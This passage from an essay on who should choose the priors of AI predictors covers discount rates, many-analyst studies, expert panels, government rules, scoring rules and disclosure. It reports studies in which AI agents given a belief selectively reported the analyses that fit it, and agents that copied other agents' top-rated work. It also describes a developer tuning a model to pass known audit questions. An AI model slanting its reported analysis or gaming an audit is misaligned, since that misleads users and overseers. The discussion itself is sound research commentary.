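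In 1946 the agencies set up a joint subcommittee to find "mutually acceptable principles and procedures" for measuring benefits and costs. It produced the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), known as the Green Book. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) reports that the Green Book was voluntary until the Bureau of the Budget made many of its procedures compulsory in 1952. The Corps also hired academic economists to apply the rules. Porter writes that the change sacrificed the agencies' independence and their traditional ways of planning.

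### Why distrusted officials rely on rules

Porter calls this kind of rule-following mechanical objectivity, which means applying fixed procedures that leave no room for personal judgement. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison had used the term for 19th-century scientists who preferred photographs to drawings in their atlases, because an artist might idealize the specimen. Mechanical objectivity makes the result independent of who does the work, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is true, because officials who follow the same mistaken rule will agree with each other.

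Porter argues that heavy use of numbers is often a sign of weakness, though people often see it as a sign that experts have taken over, and that professions adopt strict rules when outsiders don't trust their judgement. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures meant little without a professional's interpretation. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence and insisted on standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. Similarly, parapsychology was one of the first branches of psychology to adopt statistical tests, because its claims were so suspect that its researchers needed all the evidence of objectivity they could find.

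In France, the state engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées had more authority than their American counterparts. They came from elite schools and had high standing in government. They also calculated benefits, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, published a pioneering method in 1844, but their position let them decide how much a calculation should count. American engineers had less protection from challenges by politicians and rival agencies, as The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* also observes. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter said that there is power in having the authority to deviate from the rules, and that public engineers often lacked the credibility to do so.

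One objection to Porter's explanation is that the Corps doesn't look weak. It had friends in Congress, it usually won, and its critics thought it far too powerful. If "weak" only means "obliged to justify itself by rules", the explanation is circular. It works better if distrust alone is the cause, and the order of events supports this version, since attacks on the Corps peaked around 1940 and the common rules followed in 1950 and 1952. But distrust doesn't always lead to rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Victorian accountants and actuaries avoided standard rules for insurance firms, even after serious scandals, by persuading the government to rely on their skill. Whether a profession ends up with such rules seems to depend on how much distrust it faces and how well it can resist them.

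Political pressure also can't be the whole explanation, since people sometimes adopt a rule because it gives better answers. Porter accepts that psychologists had good scientific reasons for using statistics. There were probably good reasons for using cost-benefit analysis too, since a government that builds dams without comparing their costs and benefits will waste money even if everyone trusts it.

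### What the discount rate decides

A rule can keep an official's own preferences out of a calculation, but whoever writes the rule has to make the value judgement instead. For dams, the most important of these judgements is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than the same benefit today. At a rate *r*, analysts divide a benefit that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)ᵗ. The total value today of a benefit *B* every year for *T* years is

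*B* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵀ) / *r*

Suppose a dam costs 20 million dollars and yields benefits of 1 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the benefits are worth 28.4 million today, and the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.42. At 6 per cent they are worth 15.8 million, and the ratio is 0.79. The government's rate for water projects was 2.5 per cent in 1957 and about 6 per cent in 1975, so the Corps could have recommended the dam in 1957 but would have had to reject it in 1975.

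A discount rate differs from a prior because it describes how much a benefit counts depending on when it arrives, not how likely something is to be true. Two engineers who agree on the chance of every future flood could still disagree about the dam because one cares more about people living there in 40 years. But people set both discount rates and priors before they see the data on a particular case, and either can decide the result. Evidence about the river can't settle the choice of discount rate, so even fifty years of perfect records would not close the gap between 1.42 and 0.79.

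Choosing the discount rate involves facts as well as values. Some economists want it to match what the money would have earned in private investment, which they can try to measure. Others want it to reflect how much society prefers benefits now to benefits later. The Congressional Research Service points out that future generations, who will receive some of the benefits, have no say in today's capital markets. A dollar of benefit in the 50th year counts as 29 cents at a rate of 2.5 per cent and 5 cents at 6 per cent.

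The rules contain other value judgements. The national total that decides most projects treats a dollar the same whether it goes to a few owners of beach houses or to thousands of taxpayers. It also leaves out benefits that the Corps doesn't value in money, which have often included wildlife habitat.

Following a rule exactly can also mean repeating a technical mistake in it. The Corps estimates benefits at constant prices, but the law requires a discount rate based on bond yields, which include inflation. If bonds yield 6 per cent and inflation is 4 per cent, a consistent calculation would use about 2 per cent, and the dam's benefit-cost ratio would be 1.57 instead of 0.79.

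An AI company whose chatbot answers political questions has a similar reason to adopt a mechanical rule. People on each side suspect it of favouring the other, and if a formula produced the prior, the company could say that nobody had chosen the answers, though somebody would have chosen the formula. If the prior were based on description length, the designers' choice of language for measuring length would affect the answers, much as the choice of discount rate affects a cost-benefit analysis.

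### Who changes the rate

Politicians have repeatedly changed the discount rate. In October 1973 a federal council raised the rate for water projects from 5.625 to 6.875 per cent. Within months Congress restored the old formula by law, which raised the value of a 50-year stream of benefits by about 19 per cent. The law still ties the rate to the yield on long-term government bonds and limits changes to a quarter of a percentage point a year.

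From 1992, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommended a discount rate of 7 per cent for most other programmes, to match the pre-tax return on private investment. The executive branch also used 7 per cent to decide which authorised water projects to put in its budget, although the Corps had planned them at a lower rate. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a floodwall and levee at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which had a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 at the planning rate of 4.125 per cent and 0.69 at 7 per cent. By 2016 the executive branch was largely leaving out projects with a ratio below 2.5 at 7 per cent.

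In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB (2023) revised Circular A-94, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis for federal programmes. It also revised Circular A-4, which covers regulations, replacing discount rates of 7 and 3 per cent with a single rate of 2 per cent (Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). After President Trump returned to office, he ordered the 2003 version of Circular A-4 restored. On 8 April 2025 OMB's director revoked the new Circular A-94 and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

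*2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) gives a rate of 2.0 per cent after inflation for projects of 30 years or more. This rate applies only to decisions such as whether to lease or buy, not to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. Water projects still have their own rate, which was 3.25 per cent for fiscal year 2026 according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). The table applies these rates to the imaginary dam regardless of the kind of decision they were meant for.

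| Discount rate | Where the government used it | Benefits today, millions | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Regulations, under the 2023 guidance | 31.4 | 1.57 |
| 3.25% | Water projects, fiscal year 2026 | 24.6 | 1.23 |
| 7% | Most programmes, under the 1992 guidance | 13.8 | 0.69 |

The dam is worth building at any discount rate below about 4.4 per cent. Better economic evidence may have justified some of the changes to the rate, but the 2025 reversal followed a change of president. Officials then had to apply the new rate as mechanically as the old one.

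### Do fixed rules keep out lobbying?

The best argument for fixed rules is that they let people compare projects. The Corps planned one Texas flood project at a discount rate of 7.625 per cent and a New Jersey coastal project at 3.375 per cent, because it assessed them in different decades. Their benefit-cost ratios can't be compared until someone recalculates both at the same rate. A fixed rate also protects officials from pressure, because if the Corps could choose a rate for each dam, any member of Congress could argue for a low one in their district. Congress had to pass a law in public to change the rate for everyone in 1974.

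But Congress often exempted bad projects from its own minimum standards, according to Facing South's *Over A Barrel*. Older projects can also remain under older rules. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that the Tocks Island dam, on the Delaware River, was still subject to the guidelines in force when Congress authorised it.

When a rule fixes one assumption, the pressure to reach a particular result also shifts to the others. Grist reports that after the economist Donald Sweeney's team failed to justify a navigation project, Corps generals disbanded it and told a new team to produce a "reasonably plausible" case. An email summarising the orders suggested that if the demand curves and traffic growth forecasts didn't show a need for the project, the team would have to find another way to show it. None of this required changing the discount rate. Unlike that rate, traffic forecasts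 are claims about facts, and they depend on priors. An AI developer who fixed the prior by rule might face the same problem with other choices, such as which records to treat as established facts.

Even so, the rules made the manipulation easier to detect. The generals needed figures showing that the project was worthwhile, and their new team kept copying Sweeney on emails about how to produce them.

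## Who should set the priors

The Corps's generals replaced an economist's team when they disliked its findings. Researchers have since tested how much results depend on the analyst when nobody is asking for a particular answer.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration lowers public support for government social policies. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of their findings, so nobody needed a striking result. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A little over half couldn't be distinguished from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate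 conclusions for two measures of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions in total, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it.

Breznau and colleagues recorded more than a hundred of the teams' decisions, along with the researchers' expertise and opinions. The decisions explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2 per cent, while 95.2 per cent remained unexplained.

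Choosing a statistical model has a similar effect to setting a prior, though it isn't strictly a prior. An analyst who reports only one model in effect gives every other defensible model a probability of zero, whereas a Bayesian system would have to spread its prior over all the defensible models.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams weren't really testing one hypothesis. The data covered six policies and several measures of immigration, most estimates were close to zero, and a single team's estimates often varied widely. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they meant to imitate the common situation in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Their reply also applies well to chatbots, because users often ask them loosely worded questions.

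Borjas and Breznau (2026) later reanalysed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Before the original analysis, each researcher had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The raw difference was small, with an average estimate of 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. After they adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills and size, the gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). Five design choices, such as whether to count all immigrants or each year's arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of this gap.

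They argued that the 2022 analysis missed this because it held design choices constant. If researchers' opinions influence their choice of model, and the model determines the estimate, comparing only teams with similar models hides the influence of opinion.

The finding rests on just nine teams that opposed immigration. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reported that the way Borjas and Breznau coded the variables had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the thesis. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer significant. According to a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and, using a looser threshold, found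 a significant effect in 88 per cent of them. Breznau and Borjas (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that they saw no reason to correct anything. They added that their critics had re-examined more than ten studies and never found one robust.

Two pairs of researchers analysed the same data on whether opinions affect research results and reached opposite conclusions. The ideological effect is unproven, and even its expected direction is uncertain. One commenter on the blog post, for example, knew libertarians who favour immigration because it might weaken support for welfare.

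### AI agents as the analysts

Political opinions can be randomly assigned to AI agents, but not to human researchers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each Claude-based agent a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

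On the immigration question, the agents with opposite beliefs differed by 0.020 on average, which Miao and colleagues describe as 72 per cent of the ideological gap between the human teams (0.028). That percentage means little if the human gap is an accident of the data, but the gap between the agents doesn't depend on the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the agents still differed by 0.008.

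The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when it chose which model to report. For example, an agent with the anti-immigration belief treated a small negative estimate as a finding, while an agent with the opposite belief attributed a nearly identical estimate to differences between countries and tried another model. Either decision is defensible, so the slant is hard to detect. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reports, and most of the human experts on each panel agreed with the reviewer on 31 of the 40 reports they checked.

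Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that belief alone had a weaker effect. Across nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often it found support. But agents pushed hard to find support reported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. The two studies' results may differ because Miao and colleagues made every agent try 100 models, which gave its belief many chances to influence the search.

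An agent's answer can also depend on which of a developer's models it runs on, even without any instruction about beliefs. Gao and Xiao (*When AI Analysts Disagree*, 2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on ten years of American stock-trading data. The two versions of Claude had stable preferences for different measures. For the hypothesis about trading volume, 95 per cent of the variation came from whether an agent counted dollars or shares. Written reviews from other AI agents hardly changed the spread of answers. Seeing the five top-rated reports made the answers converge, but mostly because the agents copied them. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

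### Developers and expert panels

In Bengio's description of Scientist AI, the posterior follows once "somebody gives us" a prior. For today's chatbots, the developer usually sets the prior, whether deliberately or not. Developers have a reasonable claim to this role because they can see how a change in training affects thousands of answers and can correct mistakes quickly, and because customers and courts know whom to blame.

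The problem with developers setting the priors is that their leanings reach every user. If 71 scholars each have a personal slant, typically about 10 percentage points in one direction or the other, and these slants are independent, their average will typically be off by only about 1.2 points. If one company's prior has a slant of 10 points, a million users all get the full 10 points. Real scholars' slants aren't independent, so their average is less accurate than this comparison suggests, but they can at least publish criticism of each other's work. A developer also has a stake in some contested questions, such as whether AI destroys jobs or whether regulation slows innovation.

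Panels of experts have less at stake and know more about the subject. In structured elicitation, the organisers ask experts for probabilities by a fixed procedure and record their reasons. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which the organisers first ask questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. An expert might be 90 per cent confident that a figure lies between 20 and 60. Experts get more weight on the real question if their ranges contain the true figure about as often as they claim and aren't too wide to be useful.

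Someone still has to choose the experts whose estimates are averaged. If eight experts put the chance that a policy works at 30 per cent and two put it at 70, the average is 38 per cent. A panel split evenly between the two views would give 50. Borjas and Breznau wrote in City Journal that fewer than one in ten of the researchers in the immigration experiment wanted stricter laws, while half wanted looser ones. They warned that a scientific consensus can be biased when most scientists feel the same way about a policy.

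Balancing the panel by opinion wouldn't solve this, because eight experts may agree because the evidence points that way. The organisers can't simply pick moderates either. In the immigration experiment, participants marked other teams' models without knowing who had designed them, and gave the best marks to models from moderate teams. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the reviewers may just have preferred conventional designs, which aren't necessarily closer to the truth.

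### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's list put more emphasis on objective and balanced information. The model Anthropic trained on the public's list showed less bias about social groups than one trained on the company's list. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and revised some of its written rules.

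The case for a public process is that it gives the people who live with an AI system's answers a say in them. But both exercises asked people how a chatbot should behave, not how likely it is that immigration weakens support for welfare. On questions of fact, a majority may be mistaken. In most years since the early 1990s, most Americans have told Gallup that crime was rising nationally, although it fell in most of those years.

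The public is better placed to settle the value judgements that surround a prior. People can decide which distinctions matter, such as whether an account of a famine should separate the government from the army, and which mistakes they would most regret. Those regrets should affect the threshold for acting on a probability, but not the probability itself.

### What governments mean by neutral and truthful

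An elected government can claim to represent everyone, and it can bind every company at once. It can also set conditions on the AI models it buys. President Trump did this on 23 July 2025, when he signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

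The text in the Federal Register (2025) defines a truth-seeking model as one that answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A neutral model is nonpartisan and doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, notes that the order allows for technical limitations and permits exceptions for national security systems.

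The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is good, and it is the part of the order most relevant to priors. The definition of neutrality is harder to apply. A model's estimate that discrimination by employers cuts some applicants' chances of an interview by a third is a factual claim, but one official might regard a high estimate as dogma and another might think the same of a low one. The ban on "intentional" slant also doesn't cover a prior that a model picked up from its training text without the company noticing.

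In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes it as a set of transparency requirements for models that agencies buy. The guidance also directs companies seeking contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. That should reveal some unintended slant, although the best-known tests of slant mostly measure tone.

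Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A developer that both chooses a prior and evaluates it has little reason to find fault with it.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and don't claim to be neutral between political views. They ban content such as incitement to subvert state power, but also require providers to make answers more accurate and reliable. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it is supposed to answer,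 so a company can't comply by avoiding politics altogether. Models must therefore be accurate within limits set by the state. These limits apply to a model's answers to users, so a model could assign a well-founded probability to an account of a protest and still be unable to report it.

The main objection to letting a state set priors, which applies to both countries, is that governments are parties to many of the disputes, such as whether their own tariffs raised prices or their own police fired first. In a democracy, the official view may also change with each election, as the discount rate did in 2025. It is safer for a state to require companies to reveal their assumptions than to dictate them.

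### Letting users choose

People who ask a question usually bear the consequences of acting on the answer, and in private life nobody else gets to choose their priors. An AI system could report the strength of the evidence and let users combine it with their own priors, as forensic scientists do for juries. This would respect users' judgement and show users who reach different conclusions that they agree about the evidence.

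Most users, however, have not thought through the probabilities they would need to supply. A question about one war depends on assumptions about dozens of others, and few people could give consistent probabilities for all of them. A user with an extreme prior would also get extreme answers that appear to carry a machine's authority.

The experiments with AI agents show that a user's belief can bias the analysis of the evidence as well as the prior. Suppose the data, properly analysed, triple the odds that a claim is true. A believer who starts at odds of 4 to 1 should reach 92 per cent, and a doubter who starts at 1 to 4 should reach 43 per cent. Now suppose each tells the system their opinion first. The believer's agent settles on an analysis that multiplies the odds by 9, and the doubter's agent on one that leaves them unchanged. The believer ends at 97 per cent and the doubter at 20 per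 cent. A system that lets users choose their priors should therefore finish analysing the data before it learns what they believe.

### What a track record can rank

All these candidates are people or institutions whose motives someone could question. It might be better to test many priors and keep those that forecast best. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

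Suppose a forecaster believes that a ceasefire has a 70 per cent chance of holding. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 90 per cent gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. If the score were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, reporting 70 per cent would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 100 per cent would give 0.30. That rule isn't proper, because forecasters would do best by exaggerating.

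Scores of this kind are closely related to Bayes' rule. The product of the probabilities that a system gave to each actual outcome is the likelihood of the whole record under that system's assumptions. If 7 of 10 events occur, the record is about 2.3 times as probable under a system that gave each event a 70 per cent chance as under one that gave each 50 per cent. If 70 of 100 occur, the ratio is about 3,700. Given enough resolved questions, a track record can distinguish between priors that no committee could agree on, whoever proposed them.

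But many contested questions never resolve. Nobody can observe what would have happened to France without the revolution of 1789, and, as with sanctions, accurate forecasts may not favour either of two rival causal theories. Anyone who argues for ranking priors on these questions by their forecasting record has to assume that skill on questions that resolve carries over to questions that don't.

How much a good forecasting record should count depends on how strongly forecasting skill goes with sound assumptions about cause and effect. Suppose 60 of 100 candidate priors have sound causal assumptions. If 80 per cent of the sound priors and 60 per cent of the others pass a forecasting test, 48 sound and 24 unsound priors remain, so the sound share rises only from 60 to 67 per cent. If both groups passed at the same rate, the share wouldn't change. Nobody can measure these pass rates for questions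 that never resolve, because nobody knows which priors are sound.

The evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers from one kind of question to another isn't very encouraging, even when the questions do resolve. Despite their record on world events, the superforecasters did not beat the AI experts on the mathematics Olympiad question, though that is only one case.

The strongest test of a prior would use causal questions whose answers later become known. If a city fills scarce places on a job-training scheme by lottery, comparing winners and losers shows what the training did, and AI systems can predict the result in advance. A prior that repeatedly does well on such predictions deserves some trust about similar programmes. But governments don't assign wars or constitutions by lottery, so the most disputed questions are the least likely to be tested this way. A track record is most useful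 for eliminating bad priors, and it may leave several rival ones.

### A community of priors

*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar, 1994) recommends analysing a medical trial under several priors, a "community of priors" in a phrase from Robert Kass and Joel Greenhouse. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and allows only a small chance, say 5 per cent, that the treatment works as well as its designers hope. An enthusiastic prior is centred on the hoped-for benefit and allows the same small chance that there is no benefit. A reference prior is roughly flat, so the trial's data largely determine the result.

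Suppose the designers hope that a drug will raise recovery rates by 10 percentage points. With 5 per cent tails, the sceptical and enthusiastic priors both have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The table gives the probability that the drug has any benefit, given a trial that measures a gain of 8 points.

| Prior | Before the trial | Small trial (standard error 5) | Larger trial (standard error 4) |
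|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 50% | 89% | 95% |
| Reference | not defined | 95% | 98% |
| Enthusiastic | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |

After the larger trial even the sceptic is 95 per cent sure, so doctors needn't settle who had the right prior, but after the small one they still have reason to disagree. A committee monitoring a trial can use the same idea to decide when to end it, stopping early for success only when the results would convince a sceptic, and for failure only when they would disappoint an enthusiast.

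Reporting the answers under several rival priors seems the most promising model for contested questions, because it doesn't require anybody to settle which prior is right. Western and Jackman did something similar when they analysed union membership with one prior for each of two rival scholars. This model also gives each candidate a sensible role, since experts from opposing camps could write the priors, track records could be used to rule out the worst ones, and the developer could report the answers from the rest.

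Choosing which priors to include in the community is still a judgement. In a drug trial, the size of the hoped-for benefit determines how far apart the sceptical and enthusiastic priors are. Political questions have no such reference point, and anyone who wants a question to look open can add an extreme prior.

The same approach can extend to the choice of statistical model. Miao and colleagues propose having many agents sample plausible analyses, then checking how unusual a reported claim is among them. By that measure, 13.5 per cent of the human analyses of immigration were in the most extreme 5 per cent of the sample. Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible ways of analysing ten published studies. For one study, only 22 per cent of those analyses found an effect in the same direction as the published one. However, an AI agent judged which analyses were defensible, so the developer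 still has influence at that step.

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible — But Here is How to Approximate It* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, applies a related idea to chatbots. They argue that no system can be fully neutral and suggest eight ways to come closer. Some apply to single answers, such as refusing, presenting several reasonable views, or disclosing a slant. Others apply to the whole system, such as using the same rules for all political topics. The last applies to the market, where people could choose among models with different leanings.

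A system that presents several views on a factual question would still need to give each a probability, and those probabilities depend on a prior. Diversity in the market avoids giving everyone one company's prior, and it would work best if the models differed as much as informed people do. Gao and Xiao's agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, and their methods became much less varied after they saw each other's best-rated work. If developers train their models on much the same text and on one another's outputs, a user who consults three chatbots may get a range of views closer to that of one.

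## Disclosing and auditing the priors of an AI predictor

Outsiders can challenge an AI system's priors only if they can find out what those priors are. The designers of a predictor like Scientist AI could publish its prior because they would have written it down. A chatbot has no written prior, so its developer could publish only measurements of its answers and the materials that shaped the model.

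### Explicit predictors

A prior over causal models can be short enough to print. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) gives an example, for causal questions that data can only partly answer. Its prior gives each possible causal link between two variables some chance of existing and covers every possible distribution of the unobserved factors. Every causal model that fits the data starts with a nonzero probability, so the prior doesn't rule out the true model in advance.

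Even this prior contains choices that people could dispute. The claim that sanctions have no direct effect on the length of a war starts with a probability of 90 per cent if the designers set the chance of a link at 10 per cent, but only 50 per cent if they set it at 50.

Scientist AI's designers would also have to publish the language the system writes its theories in, since the prior depends on how many bits each theory takes. Few readers could work out those lengths, so the designers should list them for the main rival theories on contested questions. If one account of a revolution takes 40 bits and its rival 50, the evidence would have to favour the rival by about 1,000 to 1 before the system gave them equal probability.

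In Bengio and colleagues' design, the system learns how far to trust each source. The developer could publish those estimates by topic, so that readers could see, for example, that the system trusts a state newspaper on prices but not on protests. The developer would also need to publish the rules for deciding which records count as facts, because the people who build the sorting process may enter some scientific statements as facts.

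Data selection is harder to disclose. Suppose an archive holds eight documents that clear a government of causing a famine and two that implicate it. If officials destroyed three-quarters of the implicating documents, the archive originally held eight of each. The design includes variables that represent which record was selected at each step, so its prior has to cover how likely such destruction is. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the system, which they think would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. They may be right about deliberate manipulation by outsiders, but archives and newspapers are already selective. The developer should therefore list the sources it considered but left out, as well as those it used.

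An auditor could test some assumptions without retraining the system, because the Predictor accepts conditions as part of a question. In the five-newspaper example, the 0.63 probability that soldiers fired first was a weighted average of two conditional probabilities: 0.17 if the papers denying it are more trustworthy, and 0.95 if the papers asserting it are. An auditor who gives the second assumption a weight of only 30 per cent would get 0.40 instead. This works only for assumptions that somebody has thought to state.

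### Language models

For a chatbot, the developer could disclose four kinds of information, each of which would tell outsiders something different about the implicit prior.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could learn | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix, by language, source and date | Which views the model met most often | How much this affected any particular answer |
| Instructions to raters and other written standards | Which answers the developer meant to reward | How the raters applied the instructions |
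| Every version of the system prompt, with dates | What the developer told the model before each conversation | How the model interpreted it |
| Probe results | What probabilities the model gives | Where those probabilities came from |

Probe results are the most useful of these because they measure the answers that users receive, but they require many separate chats. If a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error is about 5 points for an average of 10 chats and 1.5 points for an average of 100. An auditor would need roughly 100 chats to notice that an update had moved the model's answer by 5 points.

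A developer that knows the auditor's questions can train the model to give uncontroversial answers to those questions alone, so the auditor should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Auditors also need access to the system the public uses, because published documents can be incomplete, as Grok's prompts were.

### Reporting standards in statistics

Statisticians already have standards for disclosing priors. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) sets out six steps, from explaining the model to making the analysis reproducible. Kruschke asks researchers to justify their prior as well as state it. One way is to simulate data from the prior alone and check that the results look plausible. For example, a prior for the share of births that are girls would fail this check if it often produced simulated towns where 80 per cent of births were girls.

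The fifth step is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the inference under other reasonable priors. Researchers who use a broad prior should show that other broad priors give similar results. Those who use a prior based on earlier research should show the results under a vague prior or several differently informed ones. Both groups should also report whether any decision would change.

Depaoli and Van De Schoot (2017), in *Improving transparency and replication in Bayesian statistics*, give a similar list, the WAMBS checklist, short for "when to Worry and how to Avoid the Misuse of Bayesian Statistics". Its ten points cover what to check before and after estimating a model, how to examine the influence of the priors, and what to do after interpreting the results.

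Researchers often leave out the most important steps, which are reporting their priors and testing how much those priors affect the results (a sensitivity analysis). Kruschke cites a review of 99 articles that used Bayesian methods, in which 55.6 per cent didn't report the settings of their priors and 87.9 per cent didn't do a sensitivity analysis. In another review, of 70 articles in epidemiology, 33 didn't specify the prior and 66 reported no sensitivity analysis. AI developers would have less reason than academics to volunteer this information, since a sensitivity analysis could show customers that the product's answers depend on choices the company made.

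A developer can run a sensitivity analysis on a predictor with an explicit prior by retraining it under each alternative prior, though this would be expensive. A developer can't replace a language model's prior with another, so the closest equivalent is to change the system prompt or the training mix and report how much the answers change.

Kruschke's guidelines also assume that researchers report all the relevant data and analyses. He doesn't claim they prevent anyone from running many analyses and publishing the most convenient one. Preregistration is meant to address that.

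### Forecasts registered in advance

Scientists preregister a study by publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data, as the Transparent Psi Project did. An AI developer could do the same with a forecast. It would fix the model version, the prompt, the number of runs and the scoring rule, and post the forecast with a date that outsiders can verify. If publishing the forecast might affect the event, as with a bank run, the developer could post only a hash, a short code computed from the forecast file, and release the file afterwards so that anyone could check that it matched the code.

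Choosing the questions and recording the forecasts before the events would stop answers from leaking into the test. When a developer tests a system on past events, the model may have seen the outcome in training, or a search may return a page edited after the event. The choice of questions can also give answers away. For example, a minister's resignation in 2024 may be the reason a test asks whether he would resign that year.

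Some information would still get through. A statistics office may hold a figure for weeks before publishing it, and in that time other published data may be enough to estimate it closely. A system with quick access to such data would forecast well even if its prior were no better than those of other systems.

Preregistration doesn't help much if the developer registers many forecasts and publicises only the best. Suppose a developer runs 100 versions of a system on 20 yes-or-no questions, and every version is only guessing. Any one version has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 right, but there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 will. Hashes make this easy to hide, because the developer can post 100 of them and reveal one file. Dominus could correct for this on ForecastBench because he knew how many forecasters he had tested. A public register would need to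 list every run, including abandoned ones, with its score.

Registration also can't resolve a question that has no observable outcome, such as why a revolution began, but developers could still register predictions about evidence. Before a government opens a closed archive, they could register each system's probability that the archive contains an order to fire on the crowd. Rival theories of the revolution may give such an order very different probabilities, so opening the archive would test them.

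### Reporting the strength of the evidence

An AI system could also report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors, as forensic experts do in court. Suppose a historian finds an army radio log that is 6 times as probable if soldiers fired first as if they didn't. Three readers with different priors would reach the following conclusions.

| Prior probability that soldiers fired first | Odds after the radio log | Probability after the radio log |
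|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 to 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 24 to 1 | 0.96 |

All three can accept the system's reading of the log while disagreeing about what happened. For decision-makers, Kruschke recommends also reporting the smallest prior that would justify a decision. An editor who will publish the accusation only if it is at least 80 per cent likely needs final odds of 4 to 1, which requires prior odds of at least 2 to 3, or a probability of 40 per cent. Many readers would find it easier to judge whether their prior was above 40 per cent than to name an exact one.

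If the system reports the ratio without a prior, users may treat 6 to 1 as the odds that the claim is true. Kruschke points out that deciding on the ratio alone amounts to assuming a prior of 50 per cent. He therefore recommends showing the result for a range of priors, as the table does.

Readers could also count the same evidence twice. A reader who began at 1 in 7 and has already read about the log should be at even odds. If she then applies the system's ratio of 6, she will reach 86 per cent without having learned anything new. Similarly, multiplying two ratios of 6 to get 36 overstates the evidence if the second document was copied from the first.

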